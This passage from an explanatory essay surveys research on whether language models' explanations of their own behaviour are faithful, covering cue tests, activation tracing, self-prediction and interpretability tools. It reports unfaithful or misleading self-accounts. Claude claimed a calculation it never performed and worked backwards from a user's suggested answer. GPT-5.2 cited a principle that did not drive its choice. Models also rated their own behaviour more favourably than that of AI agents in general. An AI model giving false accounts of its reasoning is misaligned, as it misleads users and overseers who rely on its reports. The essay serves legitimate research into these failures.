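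The remaining cases may also be unrepresentative. When Dhoot and colleagues excluded questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't usually answer, it followed complex cues about half as often. Many of the original cases therefore came from those questions. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested. In Gema and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.6's reasoning suggested that it suspected an evaluation in 14% of cases where the user's message explicitly stated the preference.

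The objection doesn't yet apply everywhere, since all eleven models in Dhoot and colleagues' study still followed simple cues to some extent. But a model that ignores planted cues isn't necessarily better at explaining itself, because it may still leave out influences that nobody planted.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in prompts without planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse. For example, it might argue that one river is longer than another and then, when asked the reverse, argue that the second is longer. At least one of these arguments must be wrong, and a general tendency to say yes may have produced both answers. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful. A contradiction doesn't identify which explanation is unfaithful,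 and a factual mistake about one river could also cause the contradiction.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method that identifies meaningful patterns in a model's activations and traces how some give rise to others. The researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

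They found two processes working in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing the calculations. Claude's account resembles human confabulation in that it describes a method that would plausibly have led to the answer.

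Claude's explanation can be read more charitably as a justification, since "How did you get that?" is often a request to justify a result. A teacher who knew the answer by heart might also respond by going through the carrying. The explanation is a good proof that the answer is 95, but it seems to be false as a report of how Claude got it.

The same method can also detect when the stated reasoning didn't produce the answer. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote steps that matched its internal computation. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to find intermediate steps that would lead to it.

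Unlike the cue tests, which give rates, this evidence shows a mismatch between how the model did a particular sum and how it said it did it. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Finding the parallel processes is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find the carrying, which could be happening in the part of the computation that the method misses. At the time, a person also needed several hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, so nobody could routinely check a long chain of thought this way.

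### Reporting trained preferences

Models can also describe their decisions correctly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini new preferences and then asked the models about them. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same kind of experiment to find where a model stores Gregor Samsa's preferences about washing machines.

Here too, each of 100 characters has secret weights for five features. Macbeth, for example, is buying a flat. Plunkett and colleagues drew the weights w at random between −100 and 100, and a character prefers the option with the higher total:

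> w₁ × (value of feature 1) + … + w₅ × (value of feature 5)

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 40, and two flats differ only in these two features. The first scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for light, which gives −54 + 20 = −34. The second scores 0.2 and 0.3, which gives −12 + 12 = 0, so Macbeth chooses the second.

After training the models on 50 choices per character, the researchers estimated from new choices which weights each model was really using. These are the correlations between the stated weights and the ones the models used:

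| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random, and the first row shows that the original models' guesses were nearly worthless. They also could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations. For the last row, the researchers trained each model to report the weights of half the characters and tested it on the other half, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

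This practice also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled, such as which cereal the model thought Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could help with Jean Valjean's cereal but not with random weights.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to *say* that Macbeth dislikes high ones. It could then report this stored fact without using the process that makes the choice. Similarly, Ann may have learned long ago that she hates the heat, and may repeat this when asked why she drove, without recalling anything about that morning. Atkinson and colleagues later found that accurate reports and choices relied on the same layer, which makes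 a shared source more likely, at least in the model they studied.

Whichever reading is right, the correlations are measured across 500 weights, so any single statement, such as that ceiling height hardly mattered, could be well off. At a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones, and even 0.74 leaves almost half of it unexplained. As with Gregor Samsa, even correct weights describe a general taste rather than the reason for a particular choice.

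Li and colleagues trained models on a task that is closer to explaining an individual answer. Given a prompt that contains a hint, the trained model predicts whether the original model's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Anyone can check the prediction by removing the hint and asking the original model again. The trained model is a copy that training has changed, so strictly speaking it is not explaining itself.

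A correct prediction can still mislead, as Rob's two grounds for its message did. If the model would have reached the same answer by its own reasoning, removing the hint won't change the answer, even if the model copied the hint this time. The cue test avoids this problem because its cue points to an answer the model didn't give on its own. In ordinary use, though, a hint often agrees with what the model would have said anyway, and then neither test can show whether the hint or the reasoning produced the answer.

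## Do language models explain themselves better than outsiders can?

A model that explains itself correctly may just be guessing well, like the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study who never saw the job applicant's file. To test this, researchers have a second model try to predict or explain the first one's behaviour. If self-explanation uses something that outsiders lack, a model should explain itself better than an equally well-informed outsider can.

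The rival model also has to be capable enough, since a weak model might predict worse because it is bad at the task. Researchers can address this by swapping the roles. If each model predicts its own behavior better than the other predicts it, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

### Predicting one's own answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison with simple predictions. They might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt itself in a separate conversation to see its response.

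Before any training, models did little better than someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first. They tested both on sets of prompts that neither had seen in training:

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
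|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama predicted its own, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples of Llama's behaviour barely helped, and GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, with no new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating facts about itself that it had memorised before this training.

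Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out its answer and then picks out the second letter. This would give the model an advantage over any outsider, because the answer is its own. But the process would resemble Byrne's transparency more than an inner monitor, since the model would be working out an answer about mountains rather than examining itself.

This mechanism would also explain some of the failures. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can't run through a whole story in the instant before it replies.

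The advantage also disappeared on the question closest to self-explanation, which was whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted this correctly for itself 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour.

### Is the self just the most similar model?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object to Binder and colleagues that if models predict each other better the more alike they are, every model will predict itself best, because nothing is more like it. Similarly, Ann's identical twin might predict her choices almost as well as Ann does, without any access to Ann's mind. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so comparing them can't separate self-knowledge from similarity.

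To separate the two, they tested 21 openly available models, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They used pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except that only one was grammatical. The direct measure of a model's preference compares how likely it is to produce each sentence:

> direct preference = log Pr(sentence 1) − log Pr(sentence 2)

The second measure is how strongly the model favours one answer when asked which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable. The study then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself.

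If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-copy. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such effect. Stated preferences matched the direct preferences of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but a model's match with itself was no higher than its similarity to itself would predict. The correlations were low, never above 0.25 even within one model. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence when asked, so they seem to have understood the question.

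They repeated the test with word prediction, using real text, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Nonsense has no correct continuation that would lead all models to the same choice, so any self-knowledge should be easier to detect. They again found no self-knowledge.

These results undermine Binder and colleagues' inference but don't contradict their data. Song, Mahowald and Hu didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues' models also did badly before such training. Barez and colleagues' hypothesis of privileged access concerns what a model can do "under appropriate elicitation", so a failure to show it without training doesn't rule it out. But to answer the objection, Binder and colleagues would need to compare a model with its near-copy, which they never did.

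In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey offers an explanation that fits both studies. He accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. He denies that this shows any explicit awareness of their own processing. A near-copy of a model would have learned many of the same abstractions, so it should predict the model nearly as well as the model predicts itself.

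### Explanations that help someone predict the model

A model could be good at predicting its second letter and useless at explaining a diagnosis. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations directly, on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases:

1. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
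2. The researchers choose another patient from the same data who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain.
3. A second model, the predictor, guesses what the first model will say about the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model judges the new patient, and the researchers check both guesses.

Their measure, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

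> NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The explanations added 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictor less accurate.

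Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the scores of five predictors. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average was highest for judgments about diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Part of the shortfall arises because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no one could predict from an explanation. But an observer who knew Qwen3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

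Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 6% to 9% for most of the leading models, and 15.1% for the tiny Qwen3 0.6B.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle would have justified the first choice, but evidently wasn't the reason for it.

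To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's | Advantage, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
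| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatches in the last column.)

In every model family, self-explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same benefit. A predictor could have learned most of what it learned from Gemma's explanation of its diagnosis by reading any good model's explanation of the same diagnosis.

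The test also favors the self-explainer because the substitute explanation comes from a model that hasn't studied the first one. Suppose Gemma and Claude both diagnose heart disease, Gemma mainly because of the chest pain and Claude mainly because of the patient's age. Claude's explanation would mislead readers about Gemma. But if Claude had seen twenty of Gemma's diagnoses, it might well have noticed how much weight Gemma gives to chest pain. Every substitute also came from another model family, so similarity could account for the advantage here too.

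### Reading one's own activations

Outsiders in these studies work from text, but Li and colleagues also gave them access to a model's internals. They took patterns from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and trained several models to describe the kind of text that makes each pattern active. For example, a pattern that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names. Each explainer model received the pattern itself, inserted where a word would normally go.

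They scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 in two ways. For single patterns like those used in training, another language model rated how closely the description matched a reference label. For complete activations, which combine many patterns and did not appear in training, the score measured how well the description predicted where in a text the activation was strong.

| Explainer | Single patterns | Complete activations |
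|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Closely related models described the model's activations about as well as the model itself did, as the similarity objection predicts. The 70B model is much larger and more capable, but it did worst when it had to learn the task without help. Its activations are longer lists of numbers that encode things differently, so it needs a conversion step to take in the smaller model's activations.

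For the last row, the researchers trained the conversion in advance. They ran the same texts through both models and trained it to turn the smaller model's activations into approximations of the larger model's. This nearly tripled the larger model's score on complete activations. Much of the smaller model's advantage therefore seems to come from familiarity with the format of its own activations, which another model can also learn to read, more easily if its own format is similar. The remaining gap may reflect an imperfect conversion, since a linear formula can't capture every difference between two models.

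Even so, the handwriting advantage is useful. With less than 1% of the training examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen3 8B reached 24% to 66% of its own.

Li and colleagues found a larger gap when models predicted how an answer would change if a hint were removed. After training, Qwen3 8B's predictions about its own behaviour were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on Qwen's behaviour. Qwen may have succeeded by internally answering the question again without the hint. Llama could do the same, but it would get its own answer rather than Qwen's. The researchers didn't report results for a model closely related to Qwen.

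### Asking a model what it tends to do

People often want to know how a model behaves in general, and not only what it would say to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured this for 12 models, or versions of models, on nine tests of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules. One test recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. The researchers then asked for a prediction of each rate and correlated the predictions with what the model had done:

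| Who predicted, and from what | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", from the exact questions | 0.28 |
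| Other models about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| No model asked, only the average of the others' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't favour self-knowledge. The figure of 0.35 probably slightly overstates the other models' accuracy, because it comes from averaging their answers, which cancels out individual mistakes. When Blandfort and Pawar instead compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour separately, the predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'.

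A model can show self-knowledge only where it differs from other models. Models largely find the same subjects hard, for instance, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in their test scores is specific to one model. But even on the three tests where models differed most, their predictions about themselves were no more accurate on average than other models' predictions about them. On two of these tests, their self-predictions were more accurate than answers to the question about AI agents in general, which is slight evidence of self-knowledge.

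The larger models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at this than the smaller ones, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

Models consistently rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they put their own rates 15 percentage points lower when working from a description, and 9 points lower when shown the exact questions. On the test of ability, where a high score is flattering, they rated themselves higher. So when a model says it wouldn't deceive a user, it is predicting how AI assistants behave and adjusting the prediction in its own favour. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about a generic agent instead, which is about as accurate and less biased.

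### Explanations that keep up with changes

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so if the training examples describe its earlier behaviour, it may learn to give outdated explanations. Blandfort and Pawar found this problem when they trained four models on the models' own records. The models' predictions improved only for the kind of question they had practised, and the predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

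Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this needn't happen. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The example explanations described the original model's behaviour, and a second part of the training kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, so the correct explanation for the trained model sometimes differed from the correct one for the original.

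In those cases, the model's explanations mostly followed its new behaviour, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour. They did so 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints and 82% for judgments about who was in the wrong in a personal story, but only 63% for whether the model would refuse a request. When the researchers left out the part of the training that limited drift, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

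The training examples don't have to describe the model being trained. Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's explanations with ones that described a Llama model, even though the correct explanations for the two models agreed in only 53% of cases. After training, Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. When the researchers instead added random errors to the examples, the effect disappeared once 40% of the examples were wrong. Examples that consistently describe a different model are evidently less harmful than examples with random errors.

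They also trained a model on invented questions full of nonsense words, with answers but no explanations. The model then explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time. Another version of the model, which had practised explaining but had never seen the nonsense questions, could explain the first model's answers only at chance level.

To find the reason, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one question to another, one position at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose explanations had not kept up. The computation that produces the answer therefore seems to contribute to the explanation too, much as Gregor Samsa's accurate reports relied on the same layer as his choices. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling, but they don't claim that the model is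 aware of its own states.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the type of question matters. A model computes an answer to each prompt it receives, and training can teach it to report something about the result. No single computation represents how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so it has nothing comparable to report. This would explain why Binder and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues found advantages with single prompts, while Blandfort and Pawar found almost none with general tendencies. It would also explain why the self-reports of Guo and colleagues' model kept up with changes in its behavior, since the questions included the original prompt and the model could work out its current answer again.

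But models don't always have an advantage with single prompts either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that arose without anyone planting a cue. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led it to assume a range without working through the formula.

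The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict changes in the other's. In both cases, the outsider did as well as the model itself. This is probably because these behaviours occur somewhere in a long reply, which a model can't work out before answering yes or no. Guo and colleagues also got their weakest result with free-form replies, where they had to read the whole response to see whether the model had refused.

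Length can't be the whole explanation, because Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage over outsiders on short answers that a hint or a follow-up might change. The outsider's strength may matter too. Binder and colleagues compared Llama 70B with the more capable GPT-4o, whereas Li and colleagues used an outsider of about the same size as the target and did find an advantage with hints.

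A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may also have a record that outsiders don't see. If Claude's reasoning mentions the patient's age and its explanation repeats this, Claude has only reread what it wrote. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the advantage they found. Gemma 3, the only family in their comparison that didn't reason this way, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points, though it was still statistically significant. Five families are too few to tell how much the written reasoning contributes. Written reasoning can't explain Binder and colleagues' results, because those models had to answer without it.

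Similarity fits more of the evidence, including the finding that close relatives could describe Llama's activations. It also fits Guo and colleagues' results with nonsense questions, since the version that failed to explain the trained model hadn't learned the same answers. Another copy that had learned them would probably have explained the trained model well by working out its own answers. This kind of success depends on running nearly the same computation as the target, and a developer can do that by making as many copies of a model as it likes. Someone like Ann, who sees only the conversation, can't make copies, so she may still learn something from a model's report that she couldn't have worked out from the text.

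Most of the clear advantages appeared only after training. Before training, Qwen3 8B was exactly right about the effect of a hint just 8.9% of the time. Newer and larger models also make such simple mistakes. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) added a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answers, both models said no.

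Training can improve such predictions without giving a model any special knowledge of itself. Zeng and colleagues trained three models on questions about their own behaviour, and all three improved. But when they trained models to predict each other, a Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. The comparison used only one task, estimating how likely an edit was to change an answer, and only one pair, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed the pattern that privileged access would produce. In many cases, training may mainly teach a model how language models react to prompts, which a stronger model learns better.

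### An outsider who can see inside

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's odd behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have prevented or altered it. Using only the transcript, Opus was about as accurate as models trained on thousands of examples of their own behaviour.

The researchers then let Opus use tools that read the other model's activations. One answered questions about them, another described them in ordinary language, and a third listed the labelled patterns that were active. None of these tools made Opus's predictions more accurate, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus.

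The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When the researchers checked the ordinary-language descriptions, they found an explicit statement that the prompt had caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues don't know whether the activations contain this information and the tools miss it, or whether an observer would have to trace the computation to find it.
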